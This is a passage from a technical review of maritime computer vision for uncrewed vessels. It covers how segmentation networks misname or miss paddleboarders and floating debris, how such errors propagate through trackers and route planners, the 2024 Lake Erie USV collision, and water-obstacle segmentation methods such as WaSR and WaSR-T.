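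The confusion matrix roughly separates the two effects. Averaged over the eight classes, the network assigned 48 per cent of objects to some object class, of which 34 points were correct and 14 were wrong names. Across all 8,233 objects, it also assigned 48 per cent to an object class, but 43 points were correct and only 5 were wrong names. These rates leave out false alarms, so they don't match recognition quality exactly. Misnaming is therefore a serious problem for the rare classes but a minor one for the typical object, which is a boat.

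### Why paddleboards become boats

Part of the reason is arithmetic. For an image x, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the object is a boat and not a paddleboard:

$$\frac{P(\text{boat}\mid x)}{P(\text{paddleboard}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{boat})}{P(x\mid\text{paddleboard})}\times\frac{P(\text{boat})}{P(\text{paddleboard})}$$

The first factor on the right is the evidence in the image, and the second is how common each class is. In LaRS, the second factor is about 42. If a distant upright shape is ten times as typical of paddleboards as of boats, the odds are still 42 to 10 in favour of a boat, or 81 per cent. If the data had equal numbers of each class, the same shape would have a 91 per cent chance of being a paddleboard.

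Ordinary training pushes a network towards these odds because they minimise its errors on the training images. Guessing "boat" works well where boats outnumber paddleboards 42 to 1, but badly 300 metres off a popular beach in August, where paddleboards are more common.

The matrix fits this account. The network labelled 19 per cent of paddleboards as boats, but only 6 of the 5,554 boats as paddleboards. It labelled 16 per cent of row boats as boats, and 0.6 per cent of boats as row boats. Some of the imbalance would arise anyway, since most boats look nothing like a paddleboard.

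The imbalance also makes the fault easy to overlook. When Mask2Former labelled a real object "boat", it was right 93 per cent of the time, so an engineer who reviewed a sample of those labels would find few mistakes. The engineer would have to check the paddleboards specifically to notice that the network had named most of them wrongly or not at all.

Developers can reduce the pull of common classes by showing the network rare ones more often. The winner of the 2026 LaRS panoptic challenge did this, as Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues (2026), in *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*, report. If a class c appears in a fraction f(c) of the training images, its repeat factor is

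$$r(c)=\max\left(1,\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{f(c)}}\right)$$

and each image takes the highest factor of any class in it. A class found in 1 per cent of images gets a factor of 5, while one found in a quarter of them or more gets no boost. Repeating an image also repeats any boats in it, so the ratio of boats to paddleboards falls by less than the factor suggests. The winning team also favoured crops that contained a good part of a rare object. Its published results compare two sizes of network, both trained this way, so they don't show how much the method helped.

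Giving rare classes more weight is not enough by itself. The runner-up also did this, but its PQ on objects was 30.9, down from 39.4 for the same team's entry a year earlier. The team had switched to a different pretrained backbone and suspects the new one was worse at telling individual objects apart.

*3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) describes two entries in the previous year's contest that used language to try to improve how objects were named. The winning team checked each of its network's labels against the answer of Llama 3.2 Vision, a general model for images and text, but overall PQ fell from 53.9 to 52.1. Another team used a network that compares each region of the image with written descriptions of the classes. Before any training on LaRS, it scored 18.2 on the validation images with the dataset's own short class names,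 and 27.6 after the team added synonyms and examples, such as "building" and "vegetation" for "static obstacle". The vague names had clearly lowered its score a lot, though the example suggests that some of the gain came from shorelines rather than objects on the water.

### Why objects disappear into the water

During training, some detectors learn to ignore unfamiliar objects. Many detectors calculate an objectness score, which measures how much a patch of the image looks like an object of any kind. In principle, a log could score highly even if the detector has no class for logs, but Noguchi, Ohgushi and Yamanaka point out in *Road Obstacle Detection based on Unknown Objectness Scores* (2024) that standard training teaches detectors to treat objects without a class as background, so the score doesn't help with them.

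This can't be the main reason that Mask2Former lost 128 "other" objects, because LaRS includes labels for such objects. A network trained on a ships-only dataset has this problem in addition to whatever caused Mask2Former to lose those objects.

Size explains the LaRS results better. An object of height H at distance D appears about fH/D pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide, f is about 1,660. At 300 metres, a person 1.8 metres tall on a paddleboard appears about 10 pixels tall, and a log that rises 15 centimetres above the surface appears about 0.8 of a pixel tall.

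The network then reduces the image further by converting it into a series of maps, each coarser than the last. Each cell in a map summarises a square patch of the image, and the width of that patch in pixels is called the stride. The network in *PanSR* (Žust and Kristan, 2024) uses strides of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. An object 8 pixels square fills one cell at stride 8, a quarter of a cell at stride 16 and a sixteenth of a cell at stride 32. Water fills the rest of the cell and tends to dominate the summary. The finest map alone isn't enough, because distinguishing an obstacle from a reflection or a wave crest requires a wider view.

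Small vessels have modest computers, so they often shrink the image before the network processes it. In the MaCVi contest for embedded hardware, every image is reduced to 768 by 384 pixels. At that size, the paddler in the example is 4 pixels tall and the log is a third of a pixel tall. In their 2025 report, Kiefer and colleagues attribute the embedded networks' poorer results in scenes with many small obstacles to this fixed input size. Teams in the 2026 thermal-image contest, where 63 per cent of objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, reported that processing images at higher resolution helped with small objects more than any other change.

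Networks can also lose an object after its features have survived the shrinking. Mask DINO, a newer design than Mask2Former, starts from a fixed number of candidate points, which are the highest-scoring cells in its maps. A ferry covers thousands of cells and can take up many of these points, which may leave none for a swimmer who covers only one or two cells. Žust and Kristan identified this bias and designed PanSR, which predicts the centre of each object and chooses among the centres, so that an object's size matters less. In a version with a smaller backbone, the change raised PQ on objects from 36.0 to 39.3.

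They also found that a candidate can start on the right object and drift to a neighbouring one as the network refines it, leaving the first object unreported. The usual training method contributes to this by matching each real object to one candidate and pushing spare candidates away, often towards other objects. Two paddlers side by side can also come out as a single outline, even when there is clear water between them.

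Mask2Former starts every image from the same learned set of candidates rather than choosing them from the image, so the bias towards large objects in choosing candidates can't explain the losses in the matrix. But learned candidates did worse in the same series of tests, scoring 24.4 on objects, compared with 33.8 for candidates chosen in the usual way.

Developers can partly choose how many obstacles a network misses. The winner of the 2026 embedded contest first trained its network with errors on obstacle pixels weighted three times as heavily as errors on water or sky. Recall was 78.2 per cent and precision 56.7 per cent. After further training with equal weights, recall fell to 69.7 per cent and precision rose to 62.6 per cent. The contest's quality score barely changed, from 61.5 to 61.9, and the team took first place with the second version, which missed about three obstacles in ten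 instead of about two. A benchmark that weights false alarms and missed obstacles equally will tend to reward such choices.

Another team in that contest examined its network's misses and found that most involved small or rare obstacles in unusual light. The team cut about 30,000 obstacles out of three other maritime datasets and pasted them onto the water in its training images, using small ones more often.

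### When no name is confident enough

Mask2Former left 24 per cent of the objects in the matrix unnamed. A panoptic network proposes segments, each with a confidence score, and the software discards those that score too low. Pixels that no remaining segment covers become void.

An object's top class score can be low even when the network gives a high probability that something is there. Suppose the network gives a shape a probability of 0.40 for boat, 0.35 for row boat, 0.20 for paddle board and 0.05 for no object. Software with a cut-off of 0.5 would discard the segment because no single class reaches 0.5, even though the three obstacle classes add up to 0.95. The runner-up in the 2025 panoptic contest used that cut-off for individual objects.

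In the matrix, void regions don't single out unfamiliar objects. The network left 25 per cent of boats and 25 per cent of paddleboards unnamed, but only 17 per cent of "other" objects. Boats are so common that they make up 71 per cent of all unnamed objects, so a developer who treated every void as a sign of something new would mostly be investigating boats. Split votes between similar classes probably explain some of the unnamed objects, and small size or crowding others.

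Void regions are still useful as a sign that something may be there. When Žust and colleagues scored Mask2Former on finding obstacles of any kind, counting void as obstacle, it reached an F1 of 71.1, close to the 73.4 of the best network built for that task. False alarms on open water lower that score, so the void regions can't have added many false obstacles. An ordinary detector gives no such sign, because its output omits the rectangles it discards.

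### Networks since 2023

The matrix describes a network from 2023, and newer ones score much better on the same test:

| Network | Year | PQ, overall | PQ, objects | PQ, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Former (Swin-B) | 2023 | 41.7 | 21.8 | 94.7 |
| PanSR (Swin-L) | 2024 | 57.3 | 43.0 | 95.4 |
| Mask DINO, winner of the 2025 challenge | 2025 | 53.9 | 39.4 | 92.3 |
| M2F-DINOv3, winner of the 2026 challenge | 2026 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 95.8 |

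The objects column is more informative than the overall score, which also includes water, sky and static obstacles that every network handles well. The objects score roughly doubled from Mask2Former to PanSR and has not risen since. Six teams entered the 2026 challenge, and none beat PanSR.

PanSR's recognition quality on objects is 55.0 when names must be correct and 75.8 when names are ignored, compared with 29.7 and 44.6 for Mask2Former. PanSR finds far more objects than Mask2Former and names more of them correctly. The gap between the two scores is 21 points for PanSR and 15 for Mask2Former, although the change from averaging to pooling affects both gaps. If misses and false reports were equally common, a score of 75.8 would mean that PanSR still fails to match about one object in four.

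In the 2026 report by Kiefer and colleagues, detection rates are still lowest for the smallest objects, which are also the most numerous. PanSR's lead over the challenge entries is greatest in this size group. The winning entry's backbone may be part of the reason, because it produces a single feature map at stride 16, from which the network derives its finer maps. But the winning entry beat PanSR in rain and fog, in scenes with plants or debris, and at night, though the test has very few night images.

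PanSR is also slow, processing 0.7 frames a second on a workstation graphics card. A vessel doing 10 knots would travel about seven metres between frames.

Neither *PanSR* nor the two challenge reports give results for each class. A PQ of 43.0 on objects is an average over eight classes, so recognition of paddleboards could have improved greatly or not at all. It is therefore unknown whether the best networks of 2026 still label one paddleboard in five as a boat, or still miss a quarter of "other" objects in the water. Outsiders can't measure this on the test set, because Žust and colleagues keep its labels private to stop developers tuning their networks to it. A developer could publish a confusion matrix for the 198 validation images, but if paddleboards are spread evenly through the rest of the data, those images contain only about 13 of them.

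## How a recognition error becomes a collision

A wrong label can cause damage only once the tracker and route planner act on it. How much damage it can do then depends largely on how late the error is detected and how much time the vessel had to begin with.

### How much warning the camera gives

Since an object of height H at distance D appears fH/D pixels tall, with f the focal length in pixels, a network that needs at least h pixels first detects the object at D = fH/h. If the object is stationary and the vessel approaches at speed v, the time to impact is

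$$t=\frac{D}{v}=\frac{fH}{hv}$$

As an illustration, take a camera with an image 3,840 pixels wide and a 90-degree view, which gives a focal length of 1,920 pixels, and suppose that the network needs 16 pixels. A standing figure 1.7 metres tall reaches that size at about 204 metres, and debris that rises 0.2 metres above the water at about 24 metres. At 20 knots, or 10.3 metres a second, that leaves about 20 seconds for the paddler and 2.3 seconds for the debris. Other lenses and speeds give these figures:

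| Horizontal view | Object | Range | Time at 5 knots | Time at 10 knots | Time at 20 knots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | Standing figure | 204 m | 79 s | 40 s | 20 s |
| 90° | Debris | 24 m | 9.3 s | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| 60° | Standing figure | 353 m | 137 s | 69 s | 34 s |
| 60° | Debris | 42 m | 16 s | 8.1 s | 4.0 s |
| 30° | Standing figure | 761 m | 296 s | 148 s | 74 s |
| 30° | Debris | 90 m | 35 s | 17 s | 8.7 s |

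The 16-pixel limit is an assumption, since real networks get worse gradually as objects appear smaller instead of failing at a fixed size. A narrow lens detects objects farther away but covers less of the view, so a vessel needs three 30-degree cameras to watch the sector that one 90-degree camera covers. With any lens, the vessel gets 8.5 times as much warning of the paddler as of the debris.

Shrinking this camera's image to 768 pixels across before processing, the width used in the embedded-hardware contest, cuts every detection range to a fifth. At 20 knots with the 90-degree lens, that leaves four seconds between detection and collision for the paddler and less than half a second for the debris.

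Whether the time is enough depends on the boat. If the software takes τ seconds to respond and the boat then slows at a constant rate a, it stops within

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If the boat takes two seconds to respond and then slows at 1 metre per second squared (again, only illustrative values), it needs 23.5 metres to stop from 10 knots and 74 metres from 20. With the 90-degree lens, it can stop for the paddler at either speed, but for the debris only at 10 knots, with half a metre to spare. Steering away may take less room than stopping, but a boat's stern swings outwards as it turns, so a late turn can move the propeller towards the object.

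The debris figures are optimistic, because wave crests hide a low log from the camera part of the time.

### No obstacle, no manoeuvre

In simplified form, the planner that Christensen and colleagues describe picks the manoeuvre u with the lowest cost

$$J(u)=w_C\,C(u)+w_M\,M(u)+w_R\,R(u)$$

where C is the collision risk, M the effort, R the departure from the COLREGs, and the weights w set how much each one counts.

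If the network labels a log as water, the vessel's planning software doesn't penalise any manoeuvre for the risk of hitting it. With no other traffic nearby, holding course gets the lowest penalty because it requires no change in course or speed and breaks no rule. The penalty stays the same as the log gets closer, so unless the network starts to detect the log, the vessel hits it at full speed.

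A tracker rarely confirms a floating log that the network detects only occasionally. Suppose the tracker needs detections in at least three of five consecutive frames, and the network detects the log in one frame in ten. If the frames are independent, the tracker will confirm the log in less than 1 per cent of five-frame groups. Even if the network detects the log in three frames in ten, the figure is only 16 per cent. Real frames are not independent, which can help because a log that stays visible on a crest for a second may produce several detections in a row.

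Confirming a detection also takes time. At PanSR's 0.7 frames a second, three consecutive frames span 2.9 seconds, and a vessel at 20 knots covers 29 metres in that time. In the example with the 90-degree lens, the vessel would reach the debris before the tracker could confirm it.

### A paddleboarder treated as a boat

A paddleboarder labelled "boat" does add to the collision risk, but the planner may calculate that risk from the wrong numbers.

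One of these is distance. A vessel with a single camera and no radar echo can estimate distance from an object's apparent size only by assuming the object's real height. If the software assumed that the paddler, who appears 16 pixels tall at 204 metres, was a boat 3 metres high, it would estimate the distance as 360 metres. At 20 knots, the planner would calculate 35 seconds to reach the paddler when the actual time was 20. Software can avoid this error by measuring how far the object's waterline lies below the horizon, which works however the object is classified.

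A recognition error can also affect how the vessel predicts an object's movement. A tracker measures speed from successive positions, so a wrong label doesn't by itself give a wrong speed. But the planner must also predict what the object might do next, and it may use movement limits set for each class. A small motorboat can accelerate out of the way, while a paddler moving at 3 knots covers only about 15 metres in ten seconds. Mistaking the paddler for a motorboat sometimes makes the vessel more cautious, because a planner that allows for sudden acceleration will leave more room. If the paddler is instead labelled a "static obstacle" and the planner treats that as a speed of zero, it won't leave this extra room. In the 20 seconds before the vessel arrives, the paddler could move 31 metres, possibly into its new path.

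Passing distance may also depend on the class. Twenty metres might be ample between two motorboats, but the wake of a vessel passing at 20 knots could knock a paddleboarder off her board. If the network misclassifies her as a boat, the vessel may therefore pass too close. Once she is in the water, perhaps 25 centimetres of her head is visible. In the example, the network could detect her only within 30 metres, a distance the vessel covers in 2.9 seconds at 20 knots. If the tracker deletes the "boat" after several frames without a detection, the planner will treat the place where she fell as open water.

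The label can also give the USV the wrong role under the COLREGs. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way, and the other should hold its course and speed. If a paddler labelled "boat" approaches from the USV's port side and the planner treats "boat" as "power-driven vessel", the USV will hold its course and wait for her to give way, though she may not know that she is expected to. The rules let the USV act once she is clearly not giving way, but if it takes ten seconds to determine that, it has used half its warning time.

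### Labels that change from frame to frame

Some trackers link a detection to an existing track only if both have the same class. Suppose that a network outlines a paddler correctly in every frame, but labels her a boat 40 per cent of the time, a row boat 30 per cent and a paddleboard 30 per cent. If the tracker needs three matching labels in five frames to confirm a track, and the labels are independent from frame to frame, it will fail to confirm one 36 per cent of the time.

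A track that keeps restarting also gives a poor estimate of speed. If each position is uncertain by σ metres and the tracker compares two positions T seconds apart, the uncertainty in speed is about

$$\sigma_v\approx\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{T}$$

If each position estimate is uncertain by 2 metres, the estimated velocity is uncertain by 2.8 metres a second after one second of tracking, and by 0.28 after ten. A paddler moves at about 1.5 metres a second. If the tracker loses her every second, its velocity estimates are too uncertain to show whether she is moving towards the vessel's path or away from it, and the planner may change the planned course each time a new estimate arrives.

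Developers can prevent most of this by using position and outline to link detections, and by keeping a running probability for each class instead of treating every new label as a new object.

### Stops for nothing

If the vision system mistakes a patch of glitter on the water for an obstacle, the calculated collision risk rises just as it would for a real log, and the vessel may stop unnecessarily. One such stop causes a short delay, but it can also surprise a boat following close behind. Repeated stops make the vessel impractical to use.

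False alarms change how people respond to the software's warnings. Suppose the software raises three false alarms an hour and the vessel meets a dangerous log once every 100 hours. Even if the software detects every log, 300 of every 301 warnings are false. A remote operator who has dismissed the last 300 warnings will probably be slow to check the next one. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

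An owner who is tired of false alarms may ask for a higher confidence threshold. The vessel then stops less often, but the software misses logs it would previously have reported. The vessel could hit one of these logs months after the engineers seemed to have fixed the false alarms.

### What each object puts at stake

In a collision, the impact or the propeller could kill a paddleboarder. She and her board weigh much less than most vessels, so a square hit would bring her almost instantly to the vessel's speed. At 20 knots, that is the same change in speed as landing after a fall of 5.4 metres, and at 10 knots, after a fall of 1.3 metres.

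A vessel's wake can also kill a paddler without a collision. According to Boating Industry's *Coast Guard Reports Lowest-Ever Three-Year Fatality Figures* (2026), drowning caused 78 per cent of US recreational boating deaths with a known cause in 2025, and 86 per cent of those who drowned were found without a life jacket. Paddlecraft accounted for a quarter of deaths where the type of vessel was known. These figures cover every kind of accident, not just collisions, but they are a good reason to keep wakes well away from paddlers.

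Hitting debris mainly threatens the hull and propeller, and the damage depends heavily on what the debris is. The energy available to deform two colliding bodies of mass m and M is

$$E=\frac12\,\frac{mM}{m+M}\,v^2$$

For a five-tonne boat at 20 knots, the collision energy is about 10 kilojoules with a 200-kilogram log and about 210 kilojoules with a 20-tonne loaded container. Halving the speed cuts both to a quarter. These figures ignore the water that moves with each body. If the USV carries nobody, the only consequence may be damage that needs repair. On a passenger ferry, people can fall, and a small USV that floods or loses its propeller can become a low, drifting obstacle for other vessels.

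In the Coast Guard's summary figures for 2025, collisions made up 43 per cent of the 3,890 recreational incidents, or about 1,670, and 16 per cent of the deaths. That category combines collisions with other vessels, collisions with objects and groundings, so the figures don't show how often boats hit floating debris.

### The Lake Erie collision

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a motorboat on Lake Erie ran over a SeaTrac SP-48, a 16-foot uncrewed surface vessel (USV) shaped like a surfboard. As an obstacle, it had much in common with a floating log. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating the USV for research about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The 45-foot motorboat was travelling at about 20 knots, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The impact threw the motorboat's operator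 to the deck, and the USV broke up under the hull and fouled a propeller. The operator had minor injuries, the motorboat needed about $100,000 of repairs, and the USV, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released its findings on 27 October 2026. Only about a foot of the USV's hull showed above the water, in three-foot waves. Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns* reports that a sheriff's officer had earlier put the waves at two feet. The NTSB concluded that the motorboat's operator had little chance of spotting the USV, even though he had six decades of boating experience and had taken several safety courses.

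Electronics didn't help either. Swanson (2026) reports in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* that the motorboat had no AIS, which would have shown the USV's position, and that its radar mast was folded down. The rules for a boat of that size required neither AIS nor radar. Even with radar in use, the USV's fibreglass hull would probably have returned little radar energy.

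The USV did not have a proper lookout either. Its navigation cameras were off, and a pilot was monitoring it from his home. It was in "adapted hold" mode, which returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted outside a 150-foot radius. The NTSB found the pilot's monitoring passive and insufficient, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026). The USV could not assess traffic or take avoiding action by itself, and it had no way to sound a warning.

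Here a person failed to see an uncrewed craft, so the incident provides no evidence about how well neural networks recognise anything. It does show how hard such a craft is to see, even for someone with decades of practice. In the example camera, a foot of hull reaches 16 pixels at about 37 metres, a distance a boat covers in 3.6 seconds at 20 knots. Normal human eyesight resolves finer detail, about one arcminute compared with 1.8 for each of the camera's central pixels, and the operator still didn't see the USV.

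The NTSB made six recommendations. It asked the US Coast Guard to develop national standards for USV detectability, collision avoidance and safe navigation, and to put them into regulations. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* describes the three for NOAA: make its USVs detectable, test whether operators of vessels common in the area can detect them, and match monitoring to each USV's actual level of autonomy, mode and surroundings. The NTSB also asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see.

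The Coast Guard has been slow to issue national guidance. It drafted a circular on best practices for autonomous vessels in September 2020 and began drafting a separate instruction in July 2021. Swanson quotes the NTSB as finding that neither was public when the NTSB released its report.

Most of the recommendations concern whether people can see the USV. Swanson's list includes no specific recommendation to test whether a USV can detect paddleboarders or debris, although the collision-avoidance standards could include such a test. A reversed version of the test that the NTSB wants from NOAA would work well. It would measure how far away the USV detects each type of craft and object usually found in the operating area.

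### Human lookouts as a standard

A crewed boat heading into the sun's reflection near a wind farm hit a low-lying uncrewed surface vessel (USV), according to *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, an undated report by CHIRP, the British confidential incident-reporting programme. The USV sank immediately, and the crewed boat needed significant repairs. CHIRP questioned whether the boat's crew had been watching the radar and AIS properly.

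Large, familiar objects can escape notice too. The NTSB's *Cellphone Use and Lack of Proper Lookout Leads to Fatal Vessel Collision* reports that the bridge team of the ship Yangze 7 did not detect the towboat Miss Peggy until it was less than a ship's length ahead. The agency also blamed poor lookout in *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat*.

"As good as a human lookout" is an uncertain standard because accident reports can't be used to calculate a human miss rate to compare with a network's. They cover the encounters that went wrong but omit the far larger number in which someone saw the obstacle and steered around it. A fair comparison would test people and software on the same encounters, including the difficult ones.

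The cases also suggest that glare and a low profile make objects hard for both people and cameras to detect. A remote operator watching the vessel's own video is therefore a weaker backup than if the operator's errors were independent of the software's. If each missed one log in ten independently, one log in 100 would get past both, but if they mostly missed the same logs, the figure would be close to one in ten.

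### What has happened so far

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an autonomous vessel striking, or nearly striking, a paddleboarder, kayaker or swimmer because its software failed to recognise them. Crewed vessels have hurt paddlers, however. The Log's *Transportation board urges boater education mandates* mentions three kayakers injured in a collision with a commercial ferry on the Hudson River, and quotes an NTSB report in which vessel operators worried about the growing number of kayaks, canoes and stand-up paddleboards in ports. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision off California* covers a collision between two USVs. Neither case shows a failure to recognise an unfamiliar object leading to a collision. Recognition errors have been measured on test images, but it is still an inference that they could cause collisions at sea.

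The lack of cases is weak evidence that the risk is small, because some USVs operate under constant human supervision. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) describes six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers that carried radar, AIS and a camera on the Great Lakes between April and November 2026, while human pilots controlled them remotely around the clock. A season without a collision under that arrangement would provide little evidence of what the software could do alone.

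Public records may not reveal a recognition failure. NOAA's incident database lists the primary threat in the Lake Erie collision only as "Other" (NOAA, 2024). To identify a computer-vision failure, investigators would need the images, the network's output and the planner's decisions from the minutes before impact. Without these records, the owner of a USV that breaks a propeller on a log may not be able to tell which stage failed.

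The number of safe encounters is also missing, so the rule of three can't be used to calculate an upper limit on the collision rate from a record of no known collisions.

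## Detecting obstacles without naming them

To steer round a log, a route planner needs the log's position and rough size but not its name. Some researchers therefore train software to recognise water and treat anything else on the surface as an obstacle. The software then doesn't need a separate class for each kind of object.

Kristan, Sulić Kenk and colleagues (2015) gave the main argument for this approach, usually called water–obstacle segmentation, in *Fast image-based obstacle detection from unmanned surface vehicles*. They argued that detectors built for particular classes are unsuitable because an obstacle might be a piece of wood, a scuba diver or a pier, and nobody knows in advance what will turn up or what it will look like.

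### Fitting three regions to each image

Their method used no neural network. It relies on the fact that most images taken from a boat have water at the bottom, sky at the top, and land, moored boats or haze in between. Kristan and colleagues describe each region by a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the colour and position of its pixels. They add a uniform component, which gives every possible value the same density, to account for pixels that fit none of the regions. For a pixel i with measurements yᵢ,

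$$p(y_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\pi_{ik}\,\phi(y_i\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)+\pi_{i4}\,U(y_i)$$

where φ is a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, U is the uniform component, and each weight π is the prior probability that the pixel belongs to that component.

The software assigns pixels to components, re-estimates the Gaussians from those assignments, and repeats the two steps until the result settles. Weak priors learned from training images keep the regions in the right order. The method also pulls each pixel's weights towards those of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. It then treats every pixel outside the water component as an obstacle. The whole process ran at over 70 frames a second on one processor core.

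In a simplified example that uses only brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, the water in one image has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. With equal weights, the uniform component fits any pixel more than about 22 levels from the mean better than the water component does, so the software labels that pixel an obstacle. If the neighbouring pixels make water nine times as likely as an obstacle before the pixel's own brightness is considered, the threshold rises to 30 levels. The software then detects a white buoy at 220 as an obstacle, although it has no category for buoys. It also wrongly labels a wet log at 85 as water and a patch of sun glitter at 250 as an obstacle.

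As the log and the glitter show, the method's main weakness is that colour and position can't fully describe how water looks. Later researchers found that such models did badly on reflections, wakes and foam.

### Learning what water looks like

In *A water-obstacle separation and refinement network for unmanned surface vehicles*, Bovcon and Kristan (2020) still divided the image into water, sky and obstacles, but used a neural network called WaSR. Its encoder condenses the image into maps of learned features, such as textures and edges, and its decoder expands these maps into an image with a label for every pixel.

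The decoder also receives an estimate of the horizon. An inertial sensor measures the boat's tilt, which the software uses to mark every pixel below the horizon as likely water. This helps in haze, where the other networks in the comparison struggled to locate the water's edge.

WaSR's more important addition is a training penalty that separates water from obstacles inside the encoder. Rearranged slightly, it is

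$$L_{ws}=\frac{1}{N_C}\sum_{c=1}^{N_C}\frac{\frac{1}{N_W}\sum_{i\in W}(x_i^c-\mu^c)^2}{\frac{1}{N_O}\sum_{i\in O}(x_i^c-\mu^c)^2}$$

Here x is the value of feature c at pixel i, and μ is that feature's average over the water pixels. W and O are the sets of water and obstacle pixels, N_W and N_O are their sizes, and N_C is the number of features. The top of the fraction measures how much the features vary among water pixels, and the bottom measures how far the features of obstacle pixels are from the water average.

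Suppose three water pixels have the values 1, 2 and 3 for some feature, and two obstacle pixels have 3 and 4. The variance of the water values is 0.67, and the obstacle values' mean squared distance from the water mean is 2.5, so the penalty is 0.67/2.5, or 0.27. If training changes the obstacle values to 5 and 7, the penalty falls to 0.67/17, or 0.04. Training can also lower the penalty by giving ripples, glitter and reflections similar values. The formula doesn't reward similarity among obstacles, which suits a category that includes both piers and driftwood.

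WaSR's F1 score on MODD2, a set of 28 video sequences, was 14 per cent higher than the next best network's. WaSR found more obstacles than any other network tested and raised few false alarms.

Moving from a fitted model to a trained network had a drawback, though. The 2015 model can treat a pixel as an outlier simply because it fits none of the regions. WaSR has no outlier component and learns its obstacle category from labelled examples, so it detects an unfamiliar object such as a log only if the log's features fall on the obstacle side of a boundary learned from other objects. Packing water into a small part of the feature space makes this more likely but can't guarantee it. "Everything except water" therefore describes the labels, but only partly describes how the network classifies objects absent from its training data.

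Bovcon and Kristan also shrank each image to 512 by 384 pixels and ignored objects covering less than 5 by 5 pixels because they considered them no threat. That seems optimistic for debris. With a 90-degree lens, a log two metres long and 20 centimetres out of the water, seen side-on, stays below this limit until it is about 32 metres away. A vessel at 20 knots covers that distance in about three seconds.

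### Labels without names

The method also makes labelling quicker, since annotators don't have to identify the objects. Labelling every pixel of a typical maritime image takes about 20 minutes, according to Žust and Kristan (2022) in *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection*. They reduced the effort by a factor of twenty by having annotators trace the water's edge and draw a rectangle around each floating object, while an inertial sensor supplies the horizon.

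Simple rules turn these marks into partial labels. Water can't appear above the horizon or the water's edge, and an obstacle below the edge can't extend outside its rectangle. The network trains on the pixels these rules label, estimates labels for the rest, and then trains again on the completed labels. Networks trained this way did better than the same networks trained on full pixel labels and raised fewer false alarms.

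This makes it more practical to add unusual debris to a training set. Someone still has to notice the object, but an annotator then only needs to draw a box around it.

### Scoring obstacles instead of pixels

Researchers usually test these networks with the protocol of MODS, a maritime benchmark. According to Kiefer and colleagues' report on the 2023 workshop, an expert piloted a USV by hand to collect the data, at different times of day and in different weather, sometimes heading straight for an obstacle. The dataset has 63,579 annotations of dynamic objects, such as boats and swimmers, and 10,706 of the edge between water and fixed obstacles.

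The protocol scores fixed obstacles by how accurately the network places the water's edge, because mistaking the base of a pier for water can cause a collision, while mistaking its top for sky does no harm. It scores floating obstacles with the counts described earlier for LaRS, which treat an object as detected only if the network labels more than 70 per cent of its pixels as obstacle.

Counting objects matters because most pixels are easy to classify. A common alternative, mean intersection over union (mIoU), averages the overlap between predicted and true areas across water, sky and obstacles. *The 2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (2023) notes that mIoU does not reflect the detection of smaller obstacles well. On LaRS, UNet had an mIoU of 90.1 per cent but an F1 of only 15.4.

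The 70 per cent rule can count a paddleboarder as missed even when the network has detected most of the object. Suppose the visible side of a board covers 0.3 square metres and the paddler's body 0.5. A network that labels the whole body as an obstacle but the board as water has detected 63 per cent of the object, so the test records a miss. A planner given the same output would still steer away from the paddler, though perhaps not by enough to clear the ends of the board.

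MODS also gives a separate score for detection in the "danger zone", the area within 15 metres of the boat. A vessel crosses that distance in about six seconds at 5 knots and in a second and a half at 20 knots. A good danger-zone score is therefore useful for a slow harbour craft, but a fast vessel has to detect an object long before it is that close.

### Using several frames

In a single image, the reflection of a mooring post can look just like a post. Over half a second, the reflection bends and breaks up as the water moves, while the post keeps its shape. *Temporal Context for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (Žust and Kristan, 2022) introduces WaSR-T, an extension of WaSR that uses this difference.

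WaSR-T stores the encoder's output for the five previous frames and stacks it with the output for the current one. A filter moves across the stack, covering a patch three cells wide and three high in all six frames at once, and learns which changes over time are typical of reflections. The patch is larger than a single cell to allow for small movements of the boat. Storing the earlier outputs limits the extra computation, and the network ran at about 10 frames a second, compared with 15 for WaSR.

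The paper's abstract gives a 41 per cent reduction in false alarms on MODS, but its table shows a fall from 2,492 to 1,540, which is 38 per cent. Within the danger zone, false alarms fell from 629 to 261, or 59 per cent. The number of obstacles found hardly changed, either overall or in the danger zone. Using just one earlier frame removed 30 per cent of the false alarms.

MODS has 8,175 frames, so WaSR-T still produced about one false patch for every five frames. A tracker has to filter these out by waiting to confirm each detection, and that delay makes it hard to track logs that appear only intermittently.

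The advantage nearly vanished on LaRS, where WaSR scored an F1 of 61.6 and WaSR-T 62.1. Žust and colleagues suspect that the larger and more varied training set taught the single-frame network to handle reflections it had previously got wrong. The precision scores fit that explanation. The improvement on MODS came from precision, which rose from 95.1 to 96.9 per cent, whereas on LaRS precision was almost the same for both networks (59.9 and 59.7 per cent) and the small gain came from recall. WaSR-T still did better in night scenes, where a single image is most ambiguous.

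### From the coast to rivers and lakes

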